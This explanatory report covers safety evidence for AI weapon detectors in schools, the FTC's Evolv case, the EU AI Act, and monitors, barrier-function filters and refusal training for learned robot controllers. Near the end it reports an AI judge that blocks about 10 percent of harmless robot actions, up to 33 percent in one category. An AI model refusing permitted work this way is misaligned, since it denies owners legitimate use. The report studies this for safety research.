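The Maryland Center for School Safety's *Study on Detecting Deadly Weapons in Public Middle and High Schools* (2025), which surveyed all 24 of the state's school systems, found that a person needs to check every alert from every type of detector. Operator training lasted between an hour and a day. Few school systems could afford dedicated staff, and according to the study, assigning teachers and administrators instead may reduce vigilance and increase human error.

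The study also distinguishes detecting weapons from preventing violence. Seven school systems reported that detectors had made their schools safer, and some of the feedback mentioned "significant reductions in weapons" entering. But the study found no definitive research showing that the devices reduce incidents. If detectors find fewer weapons at the door, students could be leaving them at home, or they could have found another way to bring them in. One school system plans to watch for attempts to evade detection during a trial at a sporting event.

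### What the standards require

Part 1 of the biometric series, ISO/IEC (2021), specifies how to measure errors, what testers must record and report, and how to avoid bias from poorly collected data. Part 2, ISO/IEC (2007), covers tests on stored data and staged tests with live subjects. Part 6, ISO/IEC (2012), covers systems in operation, including the data an operator may keep to monitor performance. It does not cover vulnerability testing, so a full operational evaluation need not include any attempt to fool the system.

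ISO/IEC 30107 deals with spoof detection. Its third part defines the two error rates described earlier and requires testers to report the attack error rate separately for each type of attack. The standard covers attacks at the sensor, such as a mask held up to a camera, but not a false video signal fed in behind the camera.

These standards make results comparable but do not set a pass mark. A vendor can truthfully say that it tested a product under ISO/IEC 19795 even if the product did badly. The buyer or a regulator has to decide what error rate is acceptable.

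The US National Institute of Justice published a standard for walk-through metal detectors in 2003, with test objects that represent guns, knives and smaller items. It is of little use to a school that wants to test software for recognising guns in video. Certificates can also mislead buyers who do not check what they cover. Maryland's school systems consider certifications such as ISO 27001 when they assess detectors, but that standard covers information security, not how often a device finds a gun. The state's study left formal evaluations of the technology to a final report due on 1 December 2026.

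### The Evolv case

American regulators have no required accuracy test to enforce, so they have mostly acted against vendors' claims. In November 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, brought a case against Evolv Technologies, a Massachusetts company whose Express scanners were used in more than 800 schools. Visitors walk through without emptying their pockets while the scanner uses low-frequency electromagnetic fields to measure the size, shape and composition of what they carry.

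According to the FTC, Evolv claimed that Express would detect all weapons, ignore harmless belongings, and cut labour costs by 70 percent compared with metal detectors. The consumer group Truth in Advertising traced how Evolv's wording weakened from "weapons-free zones" in September 2022 to "safe zones" that November and "safer zones" a year later.

The evidence in the FTC's complaint came largely from schools. In October 2022 a student took a seven-inch knife through a scanner undetected, and someone used it to stab another student. Gizmodo reported that officials then raised the scanner's sensitivity, which doubled the false alarm rate to 50 percent. Scanners had also missed an off-duty police officer's gun and raised an alarm over a lunchbox. The company insisted that Express was not a metal detector. In a passage of the complaint quoted by the digital rights group EFF, the FTC called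 this "solely a marketing distinction" because the scanners detect only metal.

The problem was that the advertising promised high detection and few false alarms at once. Ferguson (2024), in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, summarises the allegation that the scanner did not reliably detect guns and knives at average settings, and that its false positive rate rose as high as 50 percent at higher settings. At that rate, a school with 1,000 students would need to carry out about 500 searches every morning. If each took 30 seconds, four members of staff would need just over an hour, which would use up much of the promised saving.

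Maryland's figures also raise doubts about the saving from using AI, although they don't identify products. School systems there reported that walk-through detectors need at least two people for each lane, and ideally three or four for each entrance, whether or not they use AI. The average price was about $100,000 for a device with AI and $17,500 for one without.

The second part of the complaint concerned a test by the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security, which Evolv had advertised as the work of a "fully independent third party". The FTC alleged that Evolv helped design the test, worked with the center to remove negative findings from the report, and sponsored lunches at the center's conferences. A reader of the published report could not have discovered the missing findings. A school could guard against this by asking for a test plan dated before the test began and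 for all of the test's results.

A court approved the FTC's settlement with Evolv on 5 December 2024. Under the order attached to the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), Evolv needs competent and reliable evidence for any claim about detection, false alarms, speed, labour costs or its use of AI. The evidence must come from tests or studies that qualified people have carried out objectively, using methods generally accepted in their profession. Schools that signed contracts between April 2022 and June 2023 could cancel them within 60 days of receiving a notice. This right excluded schools that had first run a pilot of at least 30 days, had bought 15 or more scanners, or had bought extra ones after more than 45 days of use, presumably because they had already seen how the product performed.

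Evolv neither admitted nor denied the allegations, and the order required no payment. Ferguson explains that the law the FTC used allows orders about future conduct but not refunds for past violations. Another commissioner, Melissa Holyoak, thought even granting the right to cancel exceeded the agency's powers. The order also sets no minimum accuracy, so Evolv may sell a scanner that misses some knives, provided its claims about the scanner are accurate.

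In a separate case, Evolv agreed in April 2026 to pay $15 million to settle investors' claims that it had misled the market about its main product, testing, contracts and accounting, according to Bloomberg Law's *Security Tech Firm Evolv Settles Investor Claims for $15 Million* (2026). Two months later the company announced that its bag scanner, eXpedite, had received a federal designation that Express already held, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv eXpedite Receives DHS SAFETY Act Designation Alongside Evolv Express* (2026). The designation limits a seller's liability in lawsuits after a terrorist attack. It is a form of government approval, but a school cannot use it to work out how many students a scanner will stop.

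The FTC has since applied the same approach to face recognition. In January 2025 it finalised an order against IntelliVision, which had claimed that its software had "zero gender or racial bias" and could not be fooled by photographs or videos. The FTC alleged that the company lacked adequate evidence for either claim. IntelliVision had also advertised that it trained the software on millions of faces, but it had used images of about 100,000 people and generated variants of those images, according to Biometric Update's *IntelliVision censured for misleading biometric accuracy and bias claims by FTC*. Variants can help a model handle different lighting and angles, but they add no new people, so they do little for groups with too few faces in the original set.

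These cases punish unsupported claims but do not compensate people harmed by a device. The Kenwood students' lawsuit, filed on 17 November 2026, may help settle whether a vendor is liable for a false alarm, the question Eberhart (2026) raises.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates security devices, their use and their advertising. Its rules depend on what a system is for. The strictest categories include remote biometric identification, which picks people out from a distance by comparing them with a database, but not software that only verifies a claimed identity, such as a phone's face unlock.

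Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans police from using live facial recognition in public places, with three exceptions. They may use it to search for missing people and victims of certain crimes, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to look for suspects in serious crimes listed in the Act. Police could not, for example, scan a shopping street for people wanted for shoplifting. National law must allow the use, and a court or independent authority must normally approve it beforehand. The Act also bans building face databases by indiscriminately collecting images from the internet or security cameras.

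Searching stored images after an event is legal but classed as high-risk, which places duties on both the maker and the user. Makers must manage risks throughout the system's life, check their training data, document the design, build in automatic logging and human oversight, and state the system's accuracy in its instructions. Users must follow those instructions, assign trained people with the authority to oversee the system, and keep its logs for at least six months. Users who have reason to think the system presents a risk must suspend its use and inform the maker and the authorities.

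Two further rules deal with false matches. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although national law can exempt the police. Police may not make a decision that has adverse legal effects on someone based only on a search of stored images. The second rule might not have protected Robert Williams, because the Detroit detectives could also cite a line-up, even though it mostly repeated the search.

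The Act's list of high-risk uses includes software that dispatches the police or sets priorities for emergency calls, but it does not name weapon detection. A camera system that looks for guns and sends pictures to a guard therefore appears to be exempt from the duties for high-risk systems, even though its false alarms can bring armed officers.

An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed most of these duties. National Law Review reports that the date for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for law enforcement, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, confirms that these systems include biometrics.

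| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Prohibitions, including the limits on live identification by police |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for makers and users of stand-alone high-risk systems, including biometric ones |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI built into products that EU safety law already covers |

According to the Data Protection Report (2026), a legal blog, the delay gives Europe's standards bodies time to finish technical standards, and makers that follow those standards will be presumed to meet the corresponding duties. Makers and users must already help their staff understand the AI they work with. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the amendment also widened the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias. This could help makers compare face recognition errors between groups.

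### Assurance for the whole alert process

A safety case for a security device has to cover everything from the camera to the officer. The table lists what an assurance plan could contain. "Required" marks measures under the EU's rules for high-risk systems from December 2027, "proposed" marks recommendations made after the Kenwood incident, and "synthesis" marks measures inferred from the evidence on gun detectors and face recognition.

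| Part of the plan | Status |
|---|---|
| A false alarm budget for each site | Synthesis |
| Drills | Proposed: training for school executives and police twice a year. Synthesis: drills that include a cancelled alert |
| A cancellation that reaches every recipient | Proposed: automatic logging by the dispatch system and a status check before officers leave. Synthesis: the word "cancelled" on the picture itself |
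| Corroboration before force or arrest | Required for remote biometric identification, with the exemptions above. Synthesis: a similar rule for gun alerts |
| Published logs | Required: keeping logs. Synthesis: publishing totals from them |
| A condition for switching off | Required: suspending a system that presents a risk. Synthesis: a trigger fixed in advance |

A false alarm budget limits how often each kind of false alarm may happen. As an illustration, take the earlier school whose detector raises 365 false alarms a year. If the vendor's reviewers forward 4 percent of them and school staff wrongly validate one in 100 of those, the expected number of needless police calls is

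365 × 0.04 × 0.01 ≈ 0.15 a year

or one in about seven years. That may seem tolerable to one school, but a district with 165 such schools would have about 24 a year. If the district will accept only one, the dispatcher's check and any other safeguards must stop about 96 percent of the remaining calls. The budget also needs a separate entry for alerts that bypass a check, as the one at Kenwood did. And it needs a minimum detection rate alongside it, measured with replicas at the same setting, or staff could meet the budget by making the detector nearly blind.

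Drills can test whether a cancellation reaches the principal, the dispatcher and the officers. Dispatchers should know that it is a drill before any car leaves, because an unannounced drill could put students in front of armed police. Drills are better at finding common faults than rare ones. Even after thirty drills without a failure, the failure rate could still be nearly 10 percent, which in a district with thousands of alerts could mean hundreds of lost cancellations. A dispatch system that automatically blocks cancelled alerts is therefore a stronger safeguard than drills alone.

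A live view from another camera, a witness or the sound of a shot could corroborate a gun alert. A second person looking at the same misleading picture adds much less. Officers can head to the school while someone checks, as long as they know that the alert came from software and that nobody has confirmed a gun.

Published logs would give the number of objects flagged, alerts forwarded, alerts cancelled, calls to police and real guns found each school term. They would not include pictures of students. In Baltimore County, these totals could help settle the dispute over how useful the detector has been.

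The district should set the condition for switching the system off before it goes into use, when nobody has an incident to defend. A count of needless armed responses is a poor trigger on its own. If the true average is one a year, chance alone would produce three or more in about 8 percent of years. Three would therefore not prove that the system had got worse, but waiting for a fourth would put more children at risk. Earlier warnings are more useful, such as a cancellation that one recipient never saw or a replica that the detector missed twice in the same corridor. The district could also switch the system off in stages, first cutting the direct alerts to principals and police while its safety staff continue to review the pictures, and shutting down the detector only if that fails.

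## Robots: physical hazards and limits on a learned controller

A robot, unlike a security device, can hurt a person directly and within a fraction of a second. Its controller therefore needs limits that work without human intervention, and the right limits depend on the hazard.

| Hazard | Example | What reduces the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Impact | An arm swings into a worker's head | Lower speed, less moving mass, padding |
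| Crushing | An arm presses a hand against a table | A cap on force, and a way to free the hand |
| Dropped load | A gripper lets go of a box above someone's foot | A gripper that stays closed without power |
| Tools | A robot turns round while holding a knife | A cover for the blade, and more distance |
| Falls | A two-legged robot topples onto a child | Less weight and height, and a controlled way down |

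### Energy, force and pressure

The energy of a moving arm is

E = ½mv²

where m is the moving mass and v is its speed. As an illustration, an arm with 10 kilograms of moving mass has 5 joules of energy at 1 metre per second and 20 joules at 2 metres per second. Doubling the speed quadruples the energy.

The force on a person depends on how quickly the arm stops. If the arm loses its 5 joules over 1 centimetre of skin and muscle, the average force is 500 newtons, about the weight of a 50-kilogram person. With 5 centimetres of soft foam, it would be about 100 newtons. Pressure is force divided by area, so the shape of the contact matters too. A force of 100 newtons produces 2 newtons per square centimetre on a flat pad of 50 square centimetres, but 1,000 on a screwdriver tip of 0.1 square centimetres, enough to cause a wound. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey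 of robot safety, notes that ISO/TS 15066, a specification for robots working beside people, lists limits for force, pressure and energy.

A slow robot can still crush someone because its motors can keep pushing after contact, so the controller has to cap force as well as speed. Stopping can still trap a person if the arm locks its brakes with a hand underneath.

A load can be more dangerous than the arm that carries it. A 5-kilogram box dropped from a height of 1 metre lands with about 49 joules of energy, ten times that of the arm in the example, even if the robot was standing still when it let go.

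### How far apart a person and a robot must stay

One way to prevent an impact is to stop the robot before a person can reach it. Suppose a person and a robot are moving towards each other, the person walking at 1.6 metres per second and the robot travelling at 1 metre per second. The robot takes 0.1 seconds to react and then brakes evenly to a stop in 0.4 seconds.

Person: 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.4) = 0.8 m

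Robot while reacting: 1 × 0.1 = 0.1 m

Robot while braking: ½ × 1 × 0.4 = 0.2 m

Together the robot and the person cover 1.1 metres, so the robot must begin to react while the person is at least that far away. Designers then add allowances for errors in the measured distance and for body parts the sensor does not track, such as an outstretched arm.

Most of the distance comes from the person walking while the robot stops, so slowing the robot also reduces how far the person walks. At 0.5 metres per second, with the same brakes, the robot stops in 0.2 seconds instead of 0.4. The distance falls from 1.1 metres to 0.58 metres, of which the robot travels only 0.1 metres.

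Delay also increases the distance a robot must keep from people. In *HazardArena*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) ran a learned controller on a real arm at two decisions a second. If a person steps forward just after one decision, half a second passes before the next. At a combined speed of 2.6 metres per second, that adds 1.3 metres to the required separation and brings the total to 2.4 metres, which is more space than is available in many kitchens. A robot that relies on a slow model to detect people must keep much further away or move much more slowly. The usual alternative is a separate, faster system that can stop the robot without waiting for the model.

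### When cutting the power is dangerous

The safe state for a robot arm bolted to the floor is usually standing still with the power off. When the power is cut, the brakes close and hold the arm in position, and the base cannot tip over. This state is not safe if the arm has trapped someone's hand.

A two-legged robot has no such state while it is upright. Its weight sits high above two small feet, and it stays up only because its motors keep correcting its balance. Without power, its joints give way or lock, and either way it can topple. If a 60-kilogram robot's centre of mass is 0.8 metres above the floor, its fall can release up to about 470 joules, nearly a hundred times the energy of the moving arm described above. People are most likely to press an emergency stop when the robot is misbehaving close to someone, which is also when a fall is most likely to hit that person.

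A better fallback is to stop walking, keep balancing, and then crouch or sit down. Crouching until the centre of mass is at 0.4 metres halves the energy of any later fall. But this sequence needs a working battery, motors, balance sensors and computer, and one of those may be what failed. Designers can add a second battery and a simple separate balance controller, or program the robot to fall away from people when it can't stay upright. They can also keep people out of the area it could fall into, which is feasible in a warehouse but much harder in a home.

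*Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviews 121 studies of humanoid robots published since 2021. Most of the studies are about physical safety, and recent work includes controllers designed to cope with hardware faults and falls.

### How a learned controller fails

Programmers used to write out a factory arm's movements in advance. Many newer robots instead use a vision-language-action model, a neural network that receives camera images, the positions of the robot's joints and an instruction such as "pick up the banana". The model produces a short batch of movements, the robot carries them out, and the model then receives new images. Developers train it mainly on demonstrations in which a person steers the robot through the task.

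A learned controller can do a task well without having learned to avoid obstacles. In *VLPSA*, Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) trained one on 430 demonstrations of putting a banana in a bowl, all on a table without obstacles. When they cluttered the table, the arm still picked up and delivered the banana but hit several objects on the way. A developer who measured only task completion would have counted this as a success.

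*Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots that carry out tasks with many steps, describes how an early mistake in perception can stay hidden until a later physical contact. For example, a robot might mistake a glass bowl for a steel one when it plans a meal, then break the bowl several steps later by gripping it as hard as it would grip steel. Checking each movement for collisions would not reveal the mistake.

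Robots can also lose track of objects that leave the camera's view and collide with them. *SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists this among the common failures of these models, along with getting stuck in narrow corners, knocking over fragile things next to the target, and disturbing barely balanced objects, such as a knife on the edge of a table.

An action can also be dangerous even when it is physically gentle. A robot asked for a drink might pour a cleaning product into a glass and hand it over without hitting anyone or exceeding any limit on speed or force. The request itself is harmless, and Feng and colleagues point out that a filter for harmful language does not check what a movement will do in a particular room. Safety here depends on recognising the bottle and knowing that its contents are poisonous.

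In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) tested how well general-purpose AI models recognize physical danger. They based many of the questions on injury reports from American hospitals. No robot moved in these tests. The best models of September 2025, which newer ones have since replaced, identified the likely injury in 92.3 percent of written scenarios on average. With videos, accuracy was 27 percent lower for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40 percent lower for GPT-5.

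The models were also poor at applying a robot's limits to a picture. In one type of question, the robot could not lift anything over 20 kilograms, and the model had to point to objects the robot could safely lift. Across all such questions, the models broke the stated limits between 38.6 and 75 percent of the time.

The models also had trouble with timing. Jindal and colleagues asked for the last moment at which someone could have prevented the injury in each video. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers were within 0.75 seconds of the human answers on average. In that time, a person and a robot approaching each other at 2.6 metres per second cover almost 2 metres. Smaller, faster models generally scored lower, and all the models did better with more time to reason. A robot maker therefore has to choose between a quick judgement and a more accurate one, and a slower judgement requires a larger separation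 distance.

An attacker can cause some of these failures, for instance by sending false signals to a distance sensor or by breaking into the robot's network. Feng and colleagues note that an unlucky reflection can cause the same sensor error by accident. Comparing readings from two types of sensor can therefore help protect against the error, whether it comes from an attack or an accident.

### A runtime monitor with a simple fallback

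Since nobody can test a learned controller in every situation, engineers can put a simpler component between it and the motors. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, trace this idea to an older design named Simplex, in which a well-verified controller can override a more capable but less verified one. A monitor for a robot arm could work as follows:

1. The learned model proposes a movement.
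2. The monitor measures the distance to the nearest person with its own sensors.
3. It calculates whether the robot could still stop in time if it made that movement.
4. If so, the movement goes ahead. If not, the fallback controller brakes.
5. The learned model regains control only when the person has moved well clear, so the robot does not switch rapidly back and forth.

The third step must allow for movement before the next check. In the earlier example, the robot needs 1.1 metres to react and stop. If the monitor checks the distance 20 times a second, the person and the robot can come 0.13 metres closer between checks. The monitor must therefore act once the distance falls to 1.23 metres, because by the next check it may be less than 1.1 metres.

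Engineers can verify such a monitor much more easily than the model because it uses one distance and a short calculation. Because it checks only distance, though, it will stop an arm from hitting a child but won't prevent harm from the glass of cleaning product. Engineers need to design the fallback as carefully as the monitor, since braking suits a fixed arm but not a robot halfway down a flight of stairs.

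Robots need different checks for different hazards. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), Google DeepMind's report on its robot models, describes a layered approach in which the model reasons about whether an action is safe and low-level systems handle dangers such as collisions.

Qin and colleagues tested a broader monitor in simulation. It checked each action against a set of rules before the robot began, watched for problems during the action, and could stop the robot or start a recovery if it found any. In 1,000 randomised trials it blocked 96.2 percent of unauthorised actions. When conditions changed partway through an action, the monitor reduced how often the robot carried on unsafely from 100 percent to 22.2 percent.

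The comparison with other methods shows why monitoring has to continue after the first check. Methods that only screened actions beforehand blocked unauthorised actions about as well as the new monitor, but they detected none of the problems that arose later. The new monitor detected 61.3 percent of those problems. It still missed more than a third, and the test did not include a physical robot.

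### Control barrier functions

A monitor that either allows a movement or brakes can make a robot jerky and slow. A control barrier function is a rule that limits the robot gradually instead. Let d be the distance to a person and d_min the smallest distance allowed. The safety margin is

h = d − d_min

and the rule is that the margin may shrink only in proportion to its present size:

dh/dt ≥ −αh

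The constant α determines how quickly the robot may use up the margin. If d_min is fixed, the margin shrinks at the speed at which the robot and the person approach each other, so the rule becomes

approach speed ≤ α(d − d_min)

With α = 1 per second, d = 1.5 metres and d_min = 0.5 metres, the limit is 1 metre per second. It falls to 0.5 metres per second at a distance of 1 metre, and to 0.1 at 0.6 metres. If the person stands still and the robot always moves at the limit, the margin (d − d_min) shrinks to 0.37 metres after one second and 0.05 after three, but in theory never reaches zero.

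A filter based on this rule changes the model's commands as little as possible. If u_model is the velocity the model proposes, the filter chooses the velocity u that makes

|u − u_model|²

as small as possible while obeying the rule. Suppose the model in the example commands 1.4 metres per second towards the person and 0.3 sideways. The filter cuts the first figure to 1 and leaves the second alone. If the model's command already obeys the rule, the filter does nothing.

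The guarantee depends on an accurate distance. Suppose the sensor overestimates d by 0.4 metres. When the person is actually 1.5 metres away, the filter uses 1.9 and allows 1.4 metres per second instead of 1. When the person is at the minimum distance of 0.5 metres, the filter still allows the robot to approach at 0.4 metres per second, and it brings the robot to rest only about 0.1 metres away. If the error were more than 0.5 metres, the robot could hit the person, and its records would contain no violation of the rule.

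The designers can allow for an error of up to 0.4 metres by raising d_min to 0.9 metres, so that the robot stays at least 0.5 metres away even with the worst error. But when the sensor is accurate, the robot stops at 0.9 metres, which may be too far to hand anything over. Better sensors therefore make the robot more useful as well as safer.

The robot must also be able to brake as hard as the rule requires. A robot moving at the limit has to slow down at a rate equal to α times its speed. At 1 metre per second with α = 1, it must slow at 1 metre per second squared, well within the 2.5 that the brakes in the earlier example can manage. With α = 5, the robot could keep its full speed until the margin was 0.2 metres, but it would then need to slow at 5 metres per second squared, twice what its brakes can manage.

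People also move. If someone 1.5 metres away walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second and the approach limit is 1 metre per second, the robot must back away at 0.6 metres per second. If a wall behind the robot prevents this, no command satisfies the rule. Wilkinson and colleagues make the same point about fast obstacles that would force an arm to exceed its top speed. A filter therefore needs a fallback for such cases.

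### Barrier functions on learned controllers

*VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds a filter of this kind to π0.5, a vision-language-action model for robot arms. Another AI model looks at the scene and names the obstacle most likely to get in the way. The software then locates that obstacle with depth cameras, fits an egg-shaped boundary around it and another around the gripper, and keeps the two apart. The calculation takes less than half a millisecond.

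The filter was tested on a simulated arm in 1,600 runs, with everyday objects placed near the target or across the arm's path. π0.5 avoided collisions in 17.1 percent of runs without the filter and 68.9 percent with it. The filter also raised task completion from 57.8 to 67.5 percent, partly because the unfiltered arm often knocked over an object that then hid or blocked the target.

Collisions still occurred in about three runs in ten, although the rule is mathematically sound. Hu and colleagues attribute them mainly to perception errors. The software sometimes picked the wrong obstacle or put it in the wrong place. It also sometimes underestimated the obstacle's size, because it discards the most distant fifth of the measured points to remove stray readings. This makes the obstacle seem further away than it is, as in the faulty sensor example. The filter protected only the gripper, so the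 rest of the arm could also hit things.

Wilkinson and colleagues extended the protection to the whole arm and anything it holds. Their filter uses a three-dimensional map of occupied space, so it does not have to choose a single obstacle. They repeated the simulated test with stricter collision detection and gave the earlier filter the correct name of the obstacle. Their figures for that filter therefore differ from the original figures.

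| Controller, in simulation | Runs without a collision | Tasks completed | Completed without a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | 23.1% | 49.1% | 18.3% |
| With the gripper filter of Hu and colleagues | 73.0% | 68.1% | 54.4% |
| With the whole-arm filter, held object unprotected | 76.7% | 52.2% | 38.0% |
| With the whole-arm filter, held object protected | 91.2% | 55.5% | 52.1% |

The full filter reduced the share of runs with a collision to about 9 percent, compared with 27 percent under the gripper filter. Much of the reduction came from protecting the held object, which is easy to forget because it is not part of the robot. But the robot completed fewer tasks with the full filter, and the number completed without a collision was about the same under both filters. Near people, an arm that stops short of its goal is clearly better than one that hits something. In a fenced-off cell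 where the worst outcome is a spilled carton of milk, the owner might prefer the gripper filter.

Some of the lost tasks show a problem with adding a filter after training. The model may keep reaching for something the filter prevents it from touching, with no plan for another route. Hu and colleagues found that their filter could also cause a distribution shift. In preventing a collision, it could push the arm into positions that were rare in the training data, such as unusually high above the table, where the model behaved erratically.

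Both teams also tested their filters on real arms. Hu and colleagues ran two tasks, each with two arrangements of obstacles. The unfiltered arm hit the obstacles, and the filtered arm avoided them. Wilkinson and colleagues had a person and a ball repeatedly enter the workspace while the arm moved a banana. The arm completed the task twice, and the calculated safety margin stayed positive. Their filter issued commands 150 times a second using a map updated 40 times a second, so a hand moving at 2 metres per second would travel 5 centimetres between map updates.

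These demonstrations show that the filters can run fast enough on real equipment, but they do not provide a collision rate, because neither team reported how many trials it ran or how many failed. Kim and colleagues separate formal guarantees, statistical evidence and looser empirical evidence. The barrier function work contains all three: a proof that holds only if the map is accurate, collision rates from simulation, and hardware runs that show only that success is possible.

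### Training a controller to avoid hazards

Developers can also train the model itself to behave more safely. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an algorithm adjusts the model to earn more reward, such as points for completing a task. In constrained training, the model also incurs a cost for each unsafe event. If J is the expected reward, C the expected cost and b the permitted cost, the aim is to

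make J as large as possible while keeping C ≤ b

The algorithm minimises −J + λ(C − b), where λ is the weight given to a violation. It raises λ while C is above the limit b and lowers it when C is below b, so developers do not have to guess the right weight in advance.

Zhang and colleagues used this method on a household robot in simulation. The robot had to find an object, pick one up, or do both, in rooms from a collection of 150,000 computer-generated homes. They compared the method with FLaRe, which trains the same kind of model for task success alone.

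| Task, in simulation | Success, FLaRe | Success, constrained | Cost per run, FLaRe | Cost per run, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 82.2% | 86.5% | 12.4 | 1.9 |
| Pick up an object | 91.2% | 92.8% | 7.1 | 0.4 |
| Find and pick up | 60.5% | 63.7% | 43.4 | 8.1 |

The total cost of violations across the three tasks fell by about 84 percent, without reducing task success. In scenes with unfamiliar goals that neither version could reach, the constrained robot accumulated an average cost of 2.2, compared with 71.7 for the FLaRe robot, which often collided with things repeatedly.

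The training scenes mattered as much as the algorithm. When Zhang and colleagues trained the robot in simple one-room scenes without special hazards, the cost in the object-finding task was 5.0 instead of 1.9. A robot is unlikely to learn to avoid a hot stove if its training scenes don't include one.

A limit on the average cost is weaker than a limit on each action. A hundred runs with one violation each have the same average as 99 runs with none and one run with a hundred. The remaining cost of 8.1 per run on the hardest task would also be unacceptable if the violations involved people. The evidence from hardware is slight. Zhang and colleagues transferred the pick-up task to a two-armed robot and showed videos of it avoiding obstacles, but did not report the number of trials.

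*ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) aims to remove the constant trade-off between reward and cost. It trains a second network to estimate whether the robot can still stay safe from its current position. Training rewards only progress on the task while the network estimates that the robot can stay safe, and only returning to safety otherwise. This resembles the decision a runtime monitor makes, but it happens during training, and the finished robot runs without a monitor.

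On five simulated tests of navigation and arm movement, the new method's cost was on average 57 percent lower than that of the method of Zhang and colleagues, and its success rate was 13 percentage points higher. Tayal and Nambi counted a run as successful only if the robot reached its goal without any violation. The new method succeeded in 32 percent of runs in its worst test and 68 percent in its best.

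The test results also depended on how the training defined danger. For most tests, a vision-language model rated each image for warning signs such as a nearby obstacle or too little room to turn. When Tayal and Nambi replaced these ratings with a record of collisions, a small wheeled robot became safer, mainly by doing less. Its safety cost fell from 6.9 to 2.8, but its success rate also fell, from 54 to 31 percent.

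Constrained training makes violations rarer, while a filter can rule out a specified type of collision if its measurements are accurate. The two could work well together, because a model that already avoids obstacles would need fewer corrections, so the filter would push it into unfamiliar positions less often.

### Instructions that are dangerous in meaning

Neither method helps much when the robot can carry out a harmful instruction smoothly. Chen and colleagues tested this with pairs of tasks that need nearly the same movements but differ in meaning. In one pair, the robot puts a power bank on a tray or on a stove. A robot that completes the first task is physically able to do the second, so if it fails to put the power bank on the stove, lack of skill is a less likely explanation.

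The team trained four models only on the safe tasks, which taught them how to place an object but not when to refuse. In simulation, as the models got better at the safe tasks, they also got better at the dangerous ones, even though their training had included no dangerous instructions.

Counting only completed hazards can make a clumsy robot look safe, so Chen and colleagues also recorded how often a robot reached the point where harm was about to happen. When told to insert an object into a power socket, the model NORA did so in 34 percent of runs and the model VLA-Adapter in 36 percent. But NORA reached the point just before harm in 62 percent of runs, compared with 46 percent for VLA-Adapter. NORA was the more dangerous of the two in this task, and its lower completion rate probably reflected poorer aim.

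To fix this, the team added examples of refusal, in which the robot receives a dangerous instruction, begins to approach the objects, and then returns to its starting position. The team generated these examples automatically and mixed them in equal numbers with the safe demonstrations.

Chen and colleagues then ran the comparison on a real arm controlled by the model π0, with 100 trials for each instruction. An operator stood by with an emergency stop, and the team used a soft mannequin in place of the baby and harmless substitutes for the dangerous materials. The figures are the percentages of trials in which the robot completed the task.

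| Task, on a real arm | Safe version, before | Dangerous version, before | Safe version, after refusal training | Dangerous version, after refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand something to a baby | 89 | 82 | 83 | 0 |
| Insert something into a socket | 33 | 25 | 33 | 1 |
| Discard a cigarette | 37 | 33 | 55 | 0 |
| Mix cleaning products | 29 | 17 | 31 | 1 |
| Throw away valuables | 42 | 41 | 35 | 0 |
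| Average | 46.0 | 39.6 | 47.4 | 0.4 |

This is the strongest hardware result among these experiments because it has a proper comparison and a stated number of trials. Refusal training almost eliminated the dangerous actions without making the robot less useful on average. With two failures in 500 trials, the true failure rate on these tasks could be a little over 1 percent. A bigger concern is that the robot may not refuse dangers unlike those in its training. In simulation, the remaining failures were mostly in pairs that looked or sounded almost alike, which suggests that the model had partly learned to recognise the appearance of a dangerous task.

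Chen and colleagues also tried leaving the robot's model unchanged and adding a separate AI model as a judge, which could hold the arm still before it did something irreversible. The judge received the camera image and the instruction. It detected every electrical and fire hazard and 93 percent of the dangers to people, but only 73 percent of the chemical hazards, which include the glass of cleaning product. It detected none of the cases in which the robot was about to damage or throw away someone's property.

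The judge also stopped harmless actions, about 10 percent of them on average and 33 percent in the fire category. At the average rate, a household robot given 100 harmless instructions a day would refuse about ten, and its owner might soon switch the judge off. The robot could ask for confirmation instead of refusing, which would be less annoying, but a small child might say yes to a dangerous action.

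## Standards and safety cases for robots

A robot maker that has added a monitor or trained a model to avoid hazards still has to convince buyers, insurers and inspectors that the robot is safe enough. To do this, makers usually rely on published standards written by committees of manufacturers, researchers and safety specialists. Most robot standards were designed around controllers that people program, so each covers only part of what can go wrong with a learned controller.

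### Reliable hardware and wrong answers

IEC 61508 is the general standard for functional safety, which is safety that depends on an electronic system working correctly, such as a sensor and brake that stop a robot when someone comes near. Feng and colleagues describe the core of this tradition as analysing the hazards and then assigning each safety function a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4. For a function in frequent use, SIL 2 allows fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours and SIL 3 fewer than one per 10 million.

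Those limits concern random hardware failures, such as a relay that sticks. Software fails because of mistakes in its specification or code, not because it wears out. To address these mistakes, IEC 61508 prescribes working methods, such as tracing every requirement to the code and tests that fulfil it. Tracing suits a program with a few thousand readable lines, but no inspector can trace a requirement to the learned weights in a neural network. The 2010 edition recommends against using artificial intelligence to correct faults at SIL 2 and above, but it has no method for assuring a network that recognises people.

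For example, a learned detector whose hardware never fails might still miss one person in 100. If someone steps into the robot's path every ten hours, the detector will miss someone once every 1,000 hours on average. That is 1,000 times the rate of dangerous hardware failures that SIL 2 allows.

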